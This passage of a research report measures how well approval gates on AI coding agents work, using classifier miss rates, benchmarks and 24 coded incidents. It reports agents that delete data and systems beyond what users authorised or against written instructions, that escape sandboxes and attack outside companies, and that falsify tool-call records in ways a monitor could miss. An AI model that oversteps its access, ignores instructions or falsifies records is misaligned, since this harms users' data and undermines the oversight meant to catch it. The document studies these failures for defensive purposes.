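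Commercial products may behave differently from the simple agent program that ran most of the tests. Wang and colleagues reran ten destructive incidents three times each in both Codex with GPT-5.6-sol and Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4.6. Both products deleted the iCloud files every time and caused no harm in the other nine incidents. In the Replit rebuild, both models asked for permission because of the code freeze. The products ran with their approval prompts switched off, so these results measure the models' caution inside the products rather than the products' gates.

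## Claude Code auto mode and Codex Auto-review: gates with measured miss rates

Claude Code's auto mode and Codex's Auto-review each let a second model answer approval prompts in place of the user. Anthropic and OpenAI have published error rates for these gates, but each company tested its own product on cases it chose. Independent researchers have found much higher miss rates on harder cases.

### How auto mode decides

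Auto mode starts with rules that don't need a model. It allows read-only tools, such as file search, and edits to files inside the project, which a developer can review and undo with version control. It also applies the user's own allow rules, except those that permit every shell command or every Python script. Auto mode suspends these because they would let the most damaging commands skip the check. Anthropic concedes that its list of suspended rules is incomplete.

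Most other calls, including shell commands, go to the classifier, a language model that works in two stages. It first gives a one-word answer on whether to block the call, under instructions to err toward blocking. The call runs if the answer is no; otherwise the model processes the same material again and reasons step by step before making the final decision.

The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or the output of its tools. Anthropic left out the explanations so that the agent couldn't persuade the classifier to approve a call. It left out tool output because attackers' instructions usually arrive there. As a result, the classifier often can't check what a command will affect. If an agent looks up a list of jobs and cancels one by its number, the classifier can't tell whose job it was. By August, Anthropic had started to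 supply some of the missing facts, such as whether a folder contains unsaved changes that a command could discard.

Anthropic designed the classifier to block, among other things, an agent that hits an authentication error and searches files for other tokens. The PocketOS deletion began in much the same way. Anthropic described this safeguard in March 2026, a month before PocketOS lost its volume, but Crane's agent was running in Cursor, not Claude Code.

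### Anthropic's test on real actions

Anthropic published results for three sets of actions in March.

| Test set | Measure | First stage alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 real tool calls from Anthropic employees' sessions | False-block rate | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| 52 real overeager actions | Miss rate | 6.6% | 17% |
| 1,000 synthetic attempts to leak data | Miss rate | 1.8% | 5.7% |

An agent's action is overeager when it is meant to help the user but goes beyond what the user authorised. The 17% is the most relevant of these figures to real incidents, because 62 of ROGUE-AI's 72 harmful cases involved no attacker.

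It is also the least certain, because 17% of 52 is only about 9 misses. For k misses in n actions, with p = k/n and z = 1.96, the Wilson method gives a 95% confidence interval of

[p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] ÷ (1 + z²/n).

With k = 9 misses in n = 52 actions, the interval runs from about 9% to 30%. The classifier's true miss rate on such actions could be anywhere from about half the published figure to nearly double it.

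The interval accounts only for chance, and the way Anthropic chose the 52 actions adds uncertainty. An employee had denied each action or a later review had flagged it, so the set excludes overeager actions that nobody noticed. Those may also be harder for a classifier to catch. Anthropic also used its set of overeager actions to tune the first stage and to decide what the classifier should read, so the miss rate on new actions could be higher.

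In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier correctly identified the danger, such as a command that would overwrite the history of a shared branch, but wrongly treated something the user had said as permission. A request to "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change) does not authorise overwriting history, and approval for one deletion does not cover the next. A rule against all such commands would have caught these cases, but it would also have blocked the ones that users wanted. Anthropic tried rewording the classifier's instructions and found no fix whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks. It advises against replacing careful human review with auto mode on high-stakes infrastructure.

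The 17% figure is for the March version of the classifier. Anthropic later strengthened it with help from Apollo Research, a company that tests AI systems for safety. Apollo inserted synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions, and the classifier's miss rate on them fell from 12% to 7%. Apollo had shared some of those attacks with Anthropic. On a set that Anthropic never received, the new version caught about half of the attacks the old one had missed and missed about 2% of those the old one had caught. Anthropic has not published a new miss rate for real overeager actions.

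### How well people review prompts

Whether auto mode is an improvement depends on how carefully people would otherwise review each call. Claude Code users approved 93% of permission prompts according to Anthropic's March article, and 97% according to its August one. A careful reviewer would also approve nearly everything if nearly every command were harmless, so these rates don't prove carelessness. But Anthropic also found that users rejected 39% of the plans Claude presented for approval, so they do object when they read a proposal closely.

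Developers also report that they don't read every prompt. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of their agents' code, 61% still often approved at least one type of action without close review. Developers who knew of security or privacy incidents did this more often than those who didn't.

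In August, Anthropic published the results of a direct test. A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid professional testers for a coding study in a prepared environment. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, which did not run even if the tester approved it. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what.

Testers blocked 143 of the 1,053 commands (13.6%), and auto mode blocked 937 (89.0%). Anthropic also reports that auto mode blocked 800 commands that a tester approved, while testers blocked 6 that auto mode allowed. Testers therefore caught only 6 of auto mode's 116 misses, and requiring approval from both would have raised the share blocked only from 89.0% to 89.6%.

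Testers also blocked fewer dangerous commands later in a session, stopping about 17% of those that came early and about 5% of those that came after 50 or more prompts, while auto mode's rate stayed the same. Fatigue is a likely explanation, but each tester received only one dangerous command, so this compares different people. Those who got through 50 prompts may have been the ones who clicked fastest from the start.

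The setting was artificial, which affects both figures. The testers had no data of their own to lose, whereas Summer Yue objected within a minute when an agent started on her real inbox, and Crane would probably have read a prompt that named his production volume. The 13.6% is therefore probably too low for an owner who receives a rare prompt about valuable data, but it may be about right for a developer who has already clicked through dozens of routine prompts.

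The test also favored the classifier, because its errors in March were mostly about whether the user had consented, and a clearly dangerous command leaves little doubt about that. Willison accepted that auto mode is better than constant prompts, but he pointed to the 11% of commands it missed and asked for more independent confirmation of Anthropic's security claims.

Many users never get a prompt to review. Anthropic reports that 25% of interactive Claude Code sessions started in the mode that skips permission checks. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the agent's actions had run with automatic approval. In 31, the prompt had not told the user enough about what the command would do. (Some reports had both problems.)

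### Harm in flagged sessions

Anthropic also compared manual approval with auto mode in real use. It examined sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged, from accounts that had agreed to the use of their data. A model graded each session for the severity of any harm and for how explicitly the user had requested the action. Harm that the user had not explicitly requested, and that was at least as serious as deleting rows from a production database, occurred in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode.

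The two groups may not be comparable, because users chose their own mode. Anthropic recommends manual review for high-stakes changes to production systems, and if people followed that advice, manual sessions would have offered more chances to do serious damage. But auto mode sessions probably ran longer and contained more actions, which would make auto mode look worse than it is.

Flagging alone could also produce the gap. Suppose each mode had 10,000 sessions, 10 of which caused serious harm. If the safety systems flagged 159 manual sessions and 417 auto mode sessions, including all the harmful ones, the shares would be 10/159 = 6.3% and 10/417 = 2.4%, even though both modes were equally safe. Anthropic doesn't give the number of flagged sessions or the total, so outsiders can't rule this out. A stronger test would assign users to a mode at random and count serious harm across all their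 sessions.

### Codex Auto-review

Codex relies more on its sandbox. Trębacz and colleagues give an illustrative snapshot of use inside OpenAI, in which 9,280 of 10,000 actions ran within the sandbox and needed no review. Auto-review approved 713 of the other 720 and denied 7. Codex found a safer way to continue after four of the denials and stopped to ask the user after the other three.

Codex's reviewer gets more information than auto mode's classifier. According to OpenAI's *Auto-review*, it receives tool outputs and the agent's visible messages, though not the agent's hidden reasoning. It can also run read-only checks, but rarely does. The reviewer could learn from a tool's output that a job belongs to a colleague, but the same output could also contain an attacker's instructions to the reviewer.

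OpenAI's published figures come from different kinds of data.

| Measure | Data | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Approved requests to leave the sandbox that users had also approved | Real traffic inside OpenAI, March 2026 | 99.1% |
| Denied overeager actions | Synthetic | 90.3% |
| Denied prompt injections that ran an attacker's code, stole secrets or uploaded data | Synthetic | 99.3% |
| Denied prompt injections, with destructive deletions and data tampering included | Synthetic | 90.2% |
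| Denied at least one action in a harmful run | Hard set of MonitoringBench, a benchmark | 96.1% |

OpenAI's internal traffic contained too few dangerous actions to measure how often Auto-review misses them, so it provides evidence only about false blocks. Auto-review refused 0.9% of the requests that users had approved, and some of those refusals may have been correct, since users also approve dangerous commands. Auto-review's miss rates all come from synthetic or benchmark cases. It missed 9.7% of synthetic overeager actions, while auto mode missed 17% of real ones, but this doesn't show that Auto-review is better because the two were tested on different kinds of cases.

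For real incidents, the 90.2% probably matters more than the 99.3%, because deletions are among the most common harms. Trębacz and colleagues say the reviewer allowed the missed cases mostly because they weren't serious enough to block, and that researchers often agreed with those decisions.

Trajectory Labs tested Auto-review in a study commissioned by Anthropic, which competes with OpenAI. It ran 72 prompt injection scenarios ten times each. Attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex succeeded 137 times (19.03%) with full access and 42 times (5.83%) with Auto-review, a reduction of about 69%. The sandbox may account for part of that reduction. OpenAI released a new version of Auto-review soon afterwards, which could perform differently.

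No attack succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode. Only 0.09% succeeded on average against recent Claude models running without auto mode. Since the agents themselves resisted nearly all the attacks, the test provides little evidence of how many the gate would catch.

### Independent tests with unclear permission

*Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li et al., 2026) introduces AmPermBench, a benchmark for the problem of consent. It has 128 requests to cancel jobs, restart services, delete stored files or remove branches, and many are vague about the target. For example, a user might ask the agent to clear "the stale jobs" for a range of tickets. The answer key permits clearing only the user's own jobs in one environment, but other people's jobs have similar names.

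In April 2026, Claude Code in auto mode attempted 253 actions that would change something. Of the 142 that went beyond the permitted targets, 115 ran, a miss rate of 81% (95% confidence interval 74% to 87%). Part of the reason was that 93 of the 253 actions were file edits inside the project, which skip the classifier. Of the 160 actions the classifier checked, it let through 64 of the 91 that went beyond the permitted targets (70%) and blocked 22 of the 69 permitted ones (32%).

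The gap for file edits exists partly because the benchmark uses project files to stand in for live systems. An agent that couldn't find the usual command could "delete" stored data by editing a list. In many real projects, such an edit would change only a local record, but it would do more damage where a live service reads its settings directly from the project's files.

Ji and colleagues warn that their rates aren't comparable with Anthropic's 17%, because they deliberately put permitted and forbidden targets side by side. An agent's ordinary work contains far fewer such cases.

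Yang, Zhou and colleagues repeated the benchmark in the autumn for *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents* (2026), using newer versions of Claude Code, Codex and Qwen Code, a similar product from Alibaba. They set up Codex to review commands inside the sandbox as well, which it doesn't do by default. Claude Code's classifier approved 13 of 24 out-of-scope actions (54%), and Codex's reviewer approved 78 of 84 (93%). The Claude Code figure is unstable, since its classifier approved 10 and then 16 of the same 24 actions on two further passes.

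Yang and colleagues found that for 132 of the 143 out-of-scope actions across the three products, the rule the action broke appeared in neither the user's request nor any earlier tool output. They then extended each request with one sentence stating whose objects the agent could change, and where, and reran the products' checks on the same actions.

| Product | Miss rate, original request | Miss rate, scope stated | False-block rate, original request | False-block rate, scope stated |
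|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 67% | 8% | 42% | 2% |
| Codex | 92% | 20–26% | 10% | 3% |
| Qwen Code | 80% | 20% | 29% | 2% |

Most of the original misses therefore fail the second test for preventability, since the gate lacked the information to tell the harmful call from a permitted one. A more capable model would not have solved this. When Yang and colleagues gave Codex's reviewer a stronger OpenAI model, the reviewer approved 82 of the 84 out-of-scope actions, compared with 77 when it used its usual model in the same test.

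Some misses remained even when the scope was clear. In one run, Codex's reviewer rated 30 actions as poorly authorised but only medium in risk. Although it had recognised that permission was lacking, it approved 16 of them, usually because they seemed small or reversible.

The added sentence also changed what the agents did. In 384 new runs that included it, none of the three agents proposed an out-of-scope action, so the gates had nothing to catch. But the researchers took each sentence from the answer key, and few users would state their limits so completely. An agent can also lose an instruction during a long session, as Yue's case suggests.

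### Stricter rules and better information

Auto mode's first stage alone is a stricter gate than both stages together. It would miss about 3 of Anthropic's 52 overeager actions instead of 9, but it would also block 850 of the 10,000 ordinary calls instead of 40.

In the synthetic test by Ali and colleagues, the gate refused requests with risk scores above a threshold. Lowering that threshold steeply increased false blocks.

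| Risk threshold | Hostile requests blocked | Legitimate requests blocked |
|---|---|---|
| 90 | 73.7% | 3.6% |
| 75 | 74.6% | 4.7% |
| 60 | 83.0% | 18.6% |
| 50 | 91.7% | 37.7% |
| 40 | 98.0% | 62.2% |
| 25 | 99.9% | 89.9% |

In a test where about half the requests were hostile, lowering the threshold from 75 to 60 blocked 92 more hostile requests and 77 more legitimate ones. If only 10 of 10,000 calls were hostile, the same change would block about one more hostile call and nearly 1,400 more legitimate ones. Users who faced that many refusals would have a strong reason to switch the gate off.

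Giving a gate better information can reduce both kinds of error at once. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) presents Caper, a gate that first runs each command in an isolated container. A model then reads a short report of what the command did, such as which files it deleted. If the model approves, Caper keeps the result. If not, Caper restores the earlier state and sends the agent the reason.

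They tested it on 102 tasks in which a harmless-looking command runs a tool that secretly destroys files, and on 102 copies in which the tool is safe. Without the report, Caper's approver let 17.6% of the dangerous tasks end in harm and blocked 61.8% of the safe copies. With the report, these figures fell to 7.8% and 1.0%.

Auto mode's design did poorly on the same tasks because the classifier receives the command but not its effects. The agent caused harm in 62.7% of tasks with the classifier and 71.6% with no gate. When Caper replaced the classifier inside Claude Code, that rate fell to 6.9%. The researchers used an OpenAI model as the classifier and a Chinese model, GLM-5.3-Flash, as the agent, so these results don't measure Anthropic's product as sold.

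In the clean-up example, Caper's report would list the deleted photographs whether the agent used `rm`, `find` or a Python script. Caper cuts the container off from the network, because it can't undo a request that has reached another company. In the PocketOS case, its report would therefore show an attempt to contact Railway, but not that the volume held production data.

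## An estimate from the documented incidents

15 Research Lab's *15RL Incident Report* (2026) examines 214 AI agent incidents from August 2025 to January 2026 and concludes that blocking disallowed actions before they ran would have prevented 190 of them, or 89%. Several features of the lab's method make that figure too high, or at least impossible to check.

### The 89% claim

The lab's 214 cases come from public disclosures, bug bounty reports, partner organisations and red-team exercises, in which testers deliberately attack a system. The lab doesn't give the number from each source. If half of the 214 were exercises and the gate would have blocked all of those, it would have prevented 83 of the 107 real incidents, or 78%. The lab also reports that prompt injection contributed to 43% of its cases, while Wang and colleagues found that it was the root cause of only 2 of 72 cases of real-world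 harm. A contributing factor is a looser standard than a root cause, but the gap suggests that many of the lab's cases were tests or demonstrations.

The lab included only agents "deployed without adequate action-gating controls". This leaves out cases where a gate existed and failed, such as Gemini CLI's unenforced deny rules, so the sample can't show how often gates fail.

The lab judged whether a gate would have prevented each incident by comparing the incident with a reference policy for SafeClaw, a tool that blocks every action its user has not explicitly allowed. The lab doesn't say whether it wrote the policy before reading the incidents, or how much legitimate work the policy would block. One of its examples is doubtful. A code-review agent read `.env` files, which hold passwords and other settings, and its summary exposed database credentials to 40 people on Slack. The lab says restricting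 the agent to the repository would have prevented this, but developers usually keep `.env` files inside the project folder, where the agent could still have read them.

The lab recommends SafeClaw without mentioning its interest in the product. Authensor built the tool, according to its *What Is SafeClaw?* (2025), and John Kearney lists himself as the founder of both Authensor and 15 Research Lab. The lab has not published the 214 cases and offers its full method only on request. Its website lists about 50 research posts, all dated February 13, 2026. In one of them, the lab claims that policies like SafeClaw's reduce incidents by 94%.

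The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association, has also reviewed ten incidents against its own framework. Such a review can show that the framework has a recommendation for each failure. It is weaker evidence that the recommendations would have worked, because the same organisation chose the framework and judged the incidents.

### Choosing the incidents

A more transparent estimate has to state which incidents it includes and how it classifies each one. The 24 incidents below meet three conditions:

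- **Harm.** A real party suffered a consequence. This excludes near misses such as the false tip to the Philadelphia police. It also excludes the agents that traded answers to a timed test on an abandoned German wiki, described in Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026), because it is unclear whom they harmed.
- **No malicious operator.** The people running the agent did not want the harm. This excludes the Chinese state-linked group that reportedly used Claude Code for espionage, which appears in the AI Incident Database's *AI agent systems*.
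- **A usable account.** A public source describes what the agent did and how it was controlled. The source may describe what the agent could do without asking, or name a setting, approval step or instruction that was supposed to restrain it.

The last condition excludes some serious losses. In December 2025, Claude Code ran `rm -rf tests/ patches/ plan/ ~/` on a developer's Mac. The final `~/` is the user's home directory, so the command deleted years of work and family photos. Adversa AI lists the guardrails for this incident as "not stated". A confirmation prompt might well have saved the files, so excluding such cases could lower the estimate.

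The 24 incidents are well-publicised cases rather than a random sample. Most have appeared in earlier sections, but six need a short account first.

**A wiped computer.** In June 2025, a Cursor user was running the agent in "YOLO mode", which executes commands without asking. During a routine software migration, the agent failed to delete some old files and then deleted everything on the machine, including Cursor. Cursor already had settings to protect against file deletion and changes outside the project, and other users said these would probably have caught the command.

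**An erased drive.** In November 2025, Google's coding tool Antigravity tried to clear a cache several folders deep on a photographer's D: drive. The path contained spaces, and the quotation marks around it were lost, so Windows read the target as `D:\` and erased the whole partition. The photographer had switched approvals off, but even an approval prompt might have shown the intended path, which looked correct. To catch the mistake, a gate would have needed a rule for working out what Windows would do with the quotation marks, which counts as a rule written after the incident.

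**A reset database.** In July 2026, a developer let Claude Code repair a website's live Supabase database. The agent ran `prisma migrate diff`, which compares database structures, and named the live database as the "shadow" copy, which Prisma clears before it starts. Antipov (2026), in *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке*, reports that this reset all 22 tables, and that the agent ran without isolation, a limited role or manual confirmation. Antipov recommends confirming every `prisma migrate` command, but a developer who had asked for database repairs would probably have approved one called "diff". A rule that checked whether the shadow and live addresses matched would have prevented the reset, but such a rule is easy to think of only after the loss. Antipov describes a partial recovery from backups, while Adversa AI later reported that the developer restored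 everything.

**Linked folders.** In September 2026, a developer asked Claude Code to test changes on a copy of a project without touching the original. The copy contained 614 Windows folders that were links to the working files. According to InternetUA's *«Я щось зламав»* (2026), the agent followed the links while clearing the copy and deleted 48,218 working files. It also destroyed the stored history needed to recover them. TechRadar's *‘Do not let programs run commands on your machine’* reports that this took 103 seconds, which left almost no chance to intervene. Clearing the copy was part of the assigned task, so only a gate that checked for links could have recognised the danger. When Wang and colleagues rebuilt an incident of the same type, GPT-5.6-luna caused the harm in all 30 sessions.

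**Unwanted messages.** The engineer Chris Boyd gave OpenClaw access to iMessage so that it could send him a daily news digest. Oso's *AI Agents Gone Rogue* reports that it sent him and his wife more than 500 messages and spammed random contacts. Requiring approval before the agent messaged anyone new would have protected the contacts, but not Boyd.

Wang and colleagues describe coding agents that pushed internal screenshots to public repositories under employees' accounts. Requiring the employee's approval before anything is pushed to a public repository is an ordinary precaution, and it would probably have stopped this.

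### Twenty-four incidents

The coding in this table is original to this report, and no second reviewer has checked it. "Before" means a gate known before the incident could have stopped the harm, and "after" means only a gate written after it could have. "Detection" means noticing the action in time could have limited the damage. The last column gives the answer for the task the agent was doing at the time.

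| Incident | Control at the time | Code | Would a standing limit have been enough? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cursor wipes a computer | Prompts switched off | Before | Yes |
| Replit deletes SaaStr's database | Written code freeze | Before; detection also helped | Yes |
| Cursor deletes PocketOS's volume | Guardrails advertised, perhaps not active | Before; detection also helped | Unclear |
| OpenClaw clears Summer Yue's inbox | Written instruction | Before | Yes |
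| OpenClaw messages random contacts | Access to iMessage | Before | Unclear |
| Lobstar Wilde overpays a stranger | Agent could spend from its wallet | Before | Yes |
| Coding agents publish screenshots | Employees' accounts, no confirmation | Before | Yes |
| Antigravity erases a drive | Prompts switched off | After | Yes |
| Claude Code resets a live database | Broad access, no confirmation | After; detection also helped | Yes |
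| Claude Code deletes 48,218 files | Written instruction | After | Yes |
| A saved note silences Wu's assistant | No gate on the file | After; detection could have helped | Yes |
| Cursor deletes files in Plan Mode | Planning mode, which failed | Detection | Yes |
| Gemini CLI deletes a branch | 14 deny rules, not enforced | Detection | No |
| Meta's agent posts wrong advice | No enforced approval | Detection | Unclear |
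| Claude Mythos 5 publishes malware on PyPI | Supposed network isolation | Detection | Yes |
| Anthropic's internal model enters a company | Supposed network isolation | Detection | Yes |
| OpenAI's agents attack Hugging Face | Sandbox, which they escaped | Detection | No |
| Claude Opus 4.7 attacks a company | Supposed network isolation | Neither | Yes |
| Early Claude Opus 4.6 enters a machine | Supposed network isolation | Neither | Yes |
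| Claude Code deletes Mike Wolak's files | Prompt, which he approved | Unknown | Yes |
| Kiro deletes part of Cost Explorer | Two-person approval, not applied | Unknown | Yes |
| Claude Code deletes DataTalks.Club | Confirmation, skipped | Unknown; detection also helped | Yes |
| Gemini CLI deletes current notes | Request to see a list first | Unknown | No |
| Claude Code deletes five project folders | Written request | Unknown | No |

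The unknown cases depend on what a person would have seen and decided. Wolak's logs recorded the output of the destructive command but not the command itself, so nobody can tell whether his prompt showed the danger. Nobody knows whether a second engineer at Amazon would have rejected Kiro's plan. Alexey Grigorev would probably have refused to destroy the DataTalks.Club systems if he had seen the full list, but he had already accepted the agent's reasoning. The owner of the five project folders might have thought that deleting them was the last step of a successful move.

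It is unclear whether a monitor would have detected the Hugging Face attack. About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files through OpenAI's internal package repository over a weekend, so there was plenty of activity to detect. OECD's *OpenAI Rogue AI Agent Hacks Hugging Face and Modal Labs Customer* (2026) reports that an agent also entered a customer's account at Modal Labs, a cloud company. But Hua and colleagues report that METR, which investigated the incident, found agents altering the results of their tool calls in about 7% of the transcripts it reviewed. A monitor that relied on those records could have missed part of the attack. Of the 44 cases in METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, five involved steps that could have fooled the user even on closer review.

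### Counts and bounds

| Code | Incidents | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Gate known beforehand | 7 | 29% |
| Gate written afterwards | 4 | 17% |
| Limited by detection in time | 6 | 25% |
| Neither | 2 | 8% |
| Unknown | 5 | 21% |

Gates known beforehand could have stopped 7 of the 24 incidents (29%) if none of the unknown cases was preventable, or 12 (50%) if all of them were. Including gates written afterwards raises the range to 11 to 16 incidents (46% to 67%).

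Three other incidents could be coded more generously. The engineer at Meta might have refused to publish the bad advice if asked to approve it. Approval before posting was a gate known beforehand, so counting this incident raises the top of the first range to 13 incidents, or 54%. The other two are the Mythos 5 and Opus 4.7 attacks, which Claude Code's auto mode would have stopped in Anthropic's replays. Hacking tests ordinarily left out classifiers like auto mode, so these two would count only under gates written afterwards. Including all three raises the top of the second range to 19 incidents, or 79%, which is still below 15 Research Lab's 89%.

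The result also depends on which incidents the sample includes. In five of the 24, the product or company already had a gate, but it failed, didn't apply or let the command through. Without those five, as in 15 Research Lab's sample, the lower bound for gates known beforehand rises from 29% to 37%, and the upper bound falls slightly, to 47%.

The estimate also depends on what counts as one incident. Anthropic's four break-ins all happened because exercises that should have been isolated had internet access. Counting them as a single incident that no gate would have stopped changes the range from 29–50% to 33–57%.

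These bounds account only for gaps in the record. Even if the 24 incidents were a random sample and all were coded correctly, the lower figure would have a 95% confidence interval of about 15% to 49%. The sample isn't random, so the true uncertainty is larger.

### What the cases share and where they differ

No outside attacker caused any of the 24 incidents, so a filter that looked only for hostile instructions would have found none. In most of them, the agent was trying to complete its assigned task with access that somebody had deliberately given it.

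Fourteen of the cases involved deletion, including all five unknowns. Gates known beforehand could therefore have stopped between 4 and 9 of the 14 deletions (29% to 64%). They could have stopped 3 of the other 10 incidents (30%). Better records of what users saw before a deletion would narrow the overall range more than better records of anything else in the table.

The deletions differ mainly in whether the harmful command looked wrong. It did at SaaStr, where the code freeze ruled out any change, and at PocketOS, where the request was plainly to delete a volume. On the D: drive, in the linked folders and in the Supabase database, the command appeared to do what the user wanted, but the computer applied it to something else. In Tom's Hardware, *Claude nukes a developer's 700 GB home directory while testing deletion safeguards* attributes another loss to a "variable collision", and *Claude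 Opus 5 mistakenly deletes dev’s entire profile directory during routine backup* describes an agent that mistook a home directory for a temporary backup.

Adversa AI sorted nine deletions by cause and found that this kind of mismatch was the most common. Switched-off guardrails accounted for perhaps half of the nine, and restoring the prompts "would not have prevented the harder half". Adversa AI sells a control layer for agents, but its finding suggests that simple prompts would prevent only some of these deletions.

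A gate that examined a command's effects would do better. Caper, which first runs a command in an isolated container, could have listed the files a deletion would remove if the container reproduced the same drives and links. Its designers would not have needed to foresee lost quotation marks or linked folders. If such gates become ordinary practice, similar future incidents will count as preventable by a gate already known when they happened.

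Standing limits would have been enough in 17 of the 24 cases (71%), more than even the upper bound for gates of both kinds. The 17 include both cases coded "neither" and all four in which the only gate that could have worked was one written after the incident. For example, a coding tool confined to its project folder could not have erased the rest of the drive, however it wrote the path.

The 71% estimate relies on hindsight, and many of the limits would have interfered with later work, such as deleting the emails that Yue approved. Limits can also fail, as OpenAI's sandbox did.

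### Recognising a call and blocking it

The table shows which harmful actions a gate could have recognised. A real gate would have missed some of them. If s is the share of incidents with a harmful call that a gate could recognise, and b is the share of those calls that it blocks, then

prevented share = s × b.

Suppose s is 0.7, which is close to the 67% upper bound that includes gates written afterwards. It is also close to the 71% of ROGUE-AI's harmful cases (51 of 72) in which the agent chose the wrong target, had unchecked authority or disregarded an instruction. A gate might not have recognised all of those cases, so 0.7 is an optimistic illustration rather than an estimate.

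Auto mode caught 83% of the real overeager actions in Anthropic's test. At that rate (b = 0.83), gates would prevent 0.7 × 0.83 = 58% of incidents. Anthropic's paid testers blocked only 13.6% of dangerous commands, and at that rate (b = 0.136) gates would prevent 9.5%. The estimate could therefore be more than half of incidents or less than a tenth, depending on who or what reviews the calls.

Neither value of b necessarily applies to the incidents in the table:

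- The 83% comes from only 52 actions, and the confidence interval around it would put the prevented share anywhere from about 49% to 64%.
- Some of auto mode's misses may have happened because it lacked the information to recognise the danger. Since s already excludes such cases, multiplying by 0.83 would count them twice and make the result too low.
- The 13.6% is probably too low for owners who rarely receive a prompt and have valuable data at stake, as in several of the deletions.
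- Both tests measured gates that were switched on and received the call. If a gate is on, covers the agent's route and enforces its decision with a probability of 90% for each, the 58% falls to 42%. Adversa AI, for example, designed its own product to let actions through if the product crashes.

The estimates are lower with the table's narrower range. If gates known beforehand could recognise 29% to 50% of incidents, they would prevent about 24% to 42% of all incidents when b is 0.83, and about 4% to 7% when b is 0.136.

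### Adding attacks and silent failures

The table contains no outside attacks and only one silent failure, the note that stopped Wu's assistant from answering. The share that gates could stop in a broader population is a weighted average,

s = w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + w₃s₃,

where w₁, w₂ and w₃ are the proportions of ordinary incidents, attacks and silent failures, and each s is the share of that group that a gate could stop.

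The share of incidents that involve an attacker varies widely between catalogues. In ROGUE-AI, only 10 of the 72 harmful incidents did. The registry compiled by Kumar and colleagues has 81 records of real harm done by a generative AI agent, of which 44 concern attacks seen in the wild, 34 concern failures without an adversary, and three came from disclosures and demonstrations. The difference may partly be because ROGUE-AI excludes incidents caused by a malicious owner, whereas the registry includes misuse.

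The calculations below use the table's 29% to 50% for ordinary incidents. They use 55% to 93% for attacks, the range for the gateway that Ali and colleagues tested on a simulated office. They assume that gates known beforehand would stop no silent failures.

| Mix of incidents | Share that gates known beforehand could stop |
|---|---|
| The 24 incidents as coded | 29–50% |
| Attacks in ROGUE-AI's proportion (10 to 62) | 33–56% |
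| Attacks in the registry's proportion (44 to 34) | 44–74% |
| The 24 incidents and an equal number of silent failures | 15–25% |
| The registry's mix and an equal number of silent failures | 22–37% |
| Three silent failures for each of the 24 incidents | 7–13% |

Adding attacks raises the estimate only because the gateway did well on constructed attacks. A real attacker can look for a route the rules don't cover, as the EchoLeak researchers did, so the figures with many attacks are probably too high. The zero for silent failures is slightly too low. For instance, an ordinary check for unknown options would have stopped Wu's system from saving hundreds of empty notes.

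The proportion of silent failures affects the estimate most, but it is unknown because many silent failures are never catalogued. The table also gives equal weight to incidents of very different severity. Weighting by money lost would give Lobstar Wilde's payment of about $450,000 far more influence than a Git branch that its owner restored.

### How far reviewers disagree

Medicine has a longer history of judging whether harm was preventable, and its reviewers often disagree. In *Estimating Hospital Deaths Due to Medical Errors*, Hayward and Hofer (2001) had 14 trained doctors conduct 383 reviews of the records of 111 patients who died in US veterans' hospitals. The doctors rated 22.7% of the deaths as at least possibly preventable by better care, but only 6.0% as probably or definitely preventable. The reliability of the ratings was 0.34 for two reviewers, on a scale where 1 is perfect,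 so a different reviewer could easily have reached a different verdict on the same death.

After adjusting for differences between reviewers, Hayward and Hofer also estimated that with better care, only 0.5% of the patients would have lived another three months in good cognitive health. Similarly, blocking one of an agent's harmful calls doesn't guarantee a good outcome. An agent that can't delete a database with one command may find another command that works.

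Even simpler judgements about agent incidents produce disagreement. Wang and colleagues had two AI models label 252 reports on six questions, and the models disagreed on at least one answer for 134 of them. Wang and colleagues measured agreement with Cohen's kappa,

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) ÷ (1 − pₑ),

where pₒ is the observed rate of agreement and pₑ is the rate expected by chance. A value of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more than chance. Kappa was 0.88 for whether an attacker was involved and what kind, but 0.65 for whether an agent's decision had caused the harm. Preventability is harder to judge than either, because the reviewer has to imagine a gate that wasn't there and predict what a person would have decided.

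Each incident in the table accounts for about four percentage points. If a second reviewer moved three of the seven cases out of "before", the lower bound would fall from 29% to 17%. The PocketOS, iMessage and screenshot cases are the most likely to be reclassified, because each depends on an assumption about what the owner would have refused or which messages a gate would have held.
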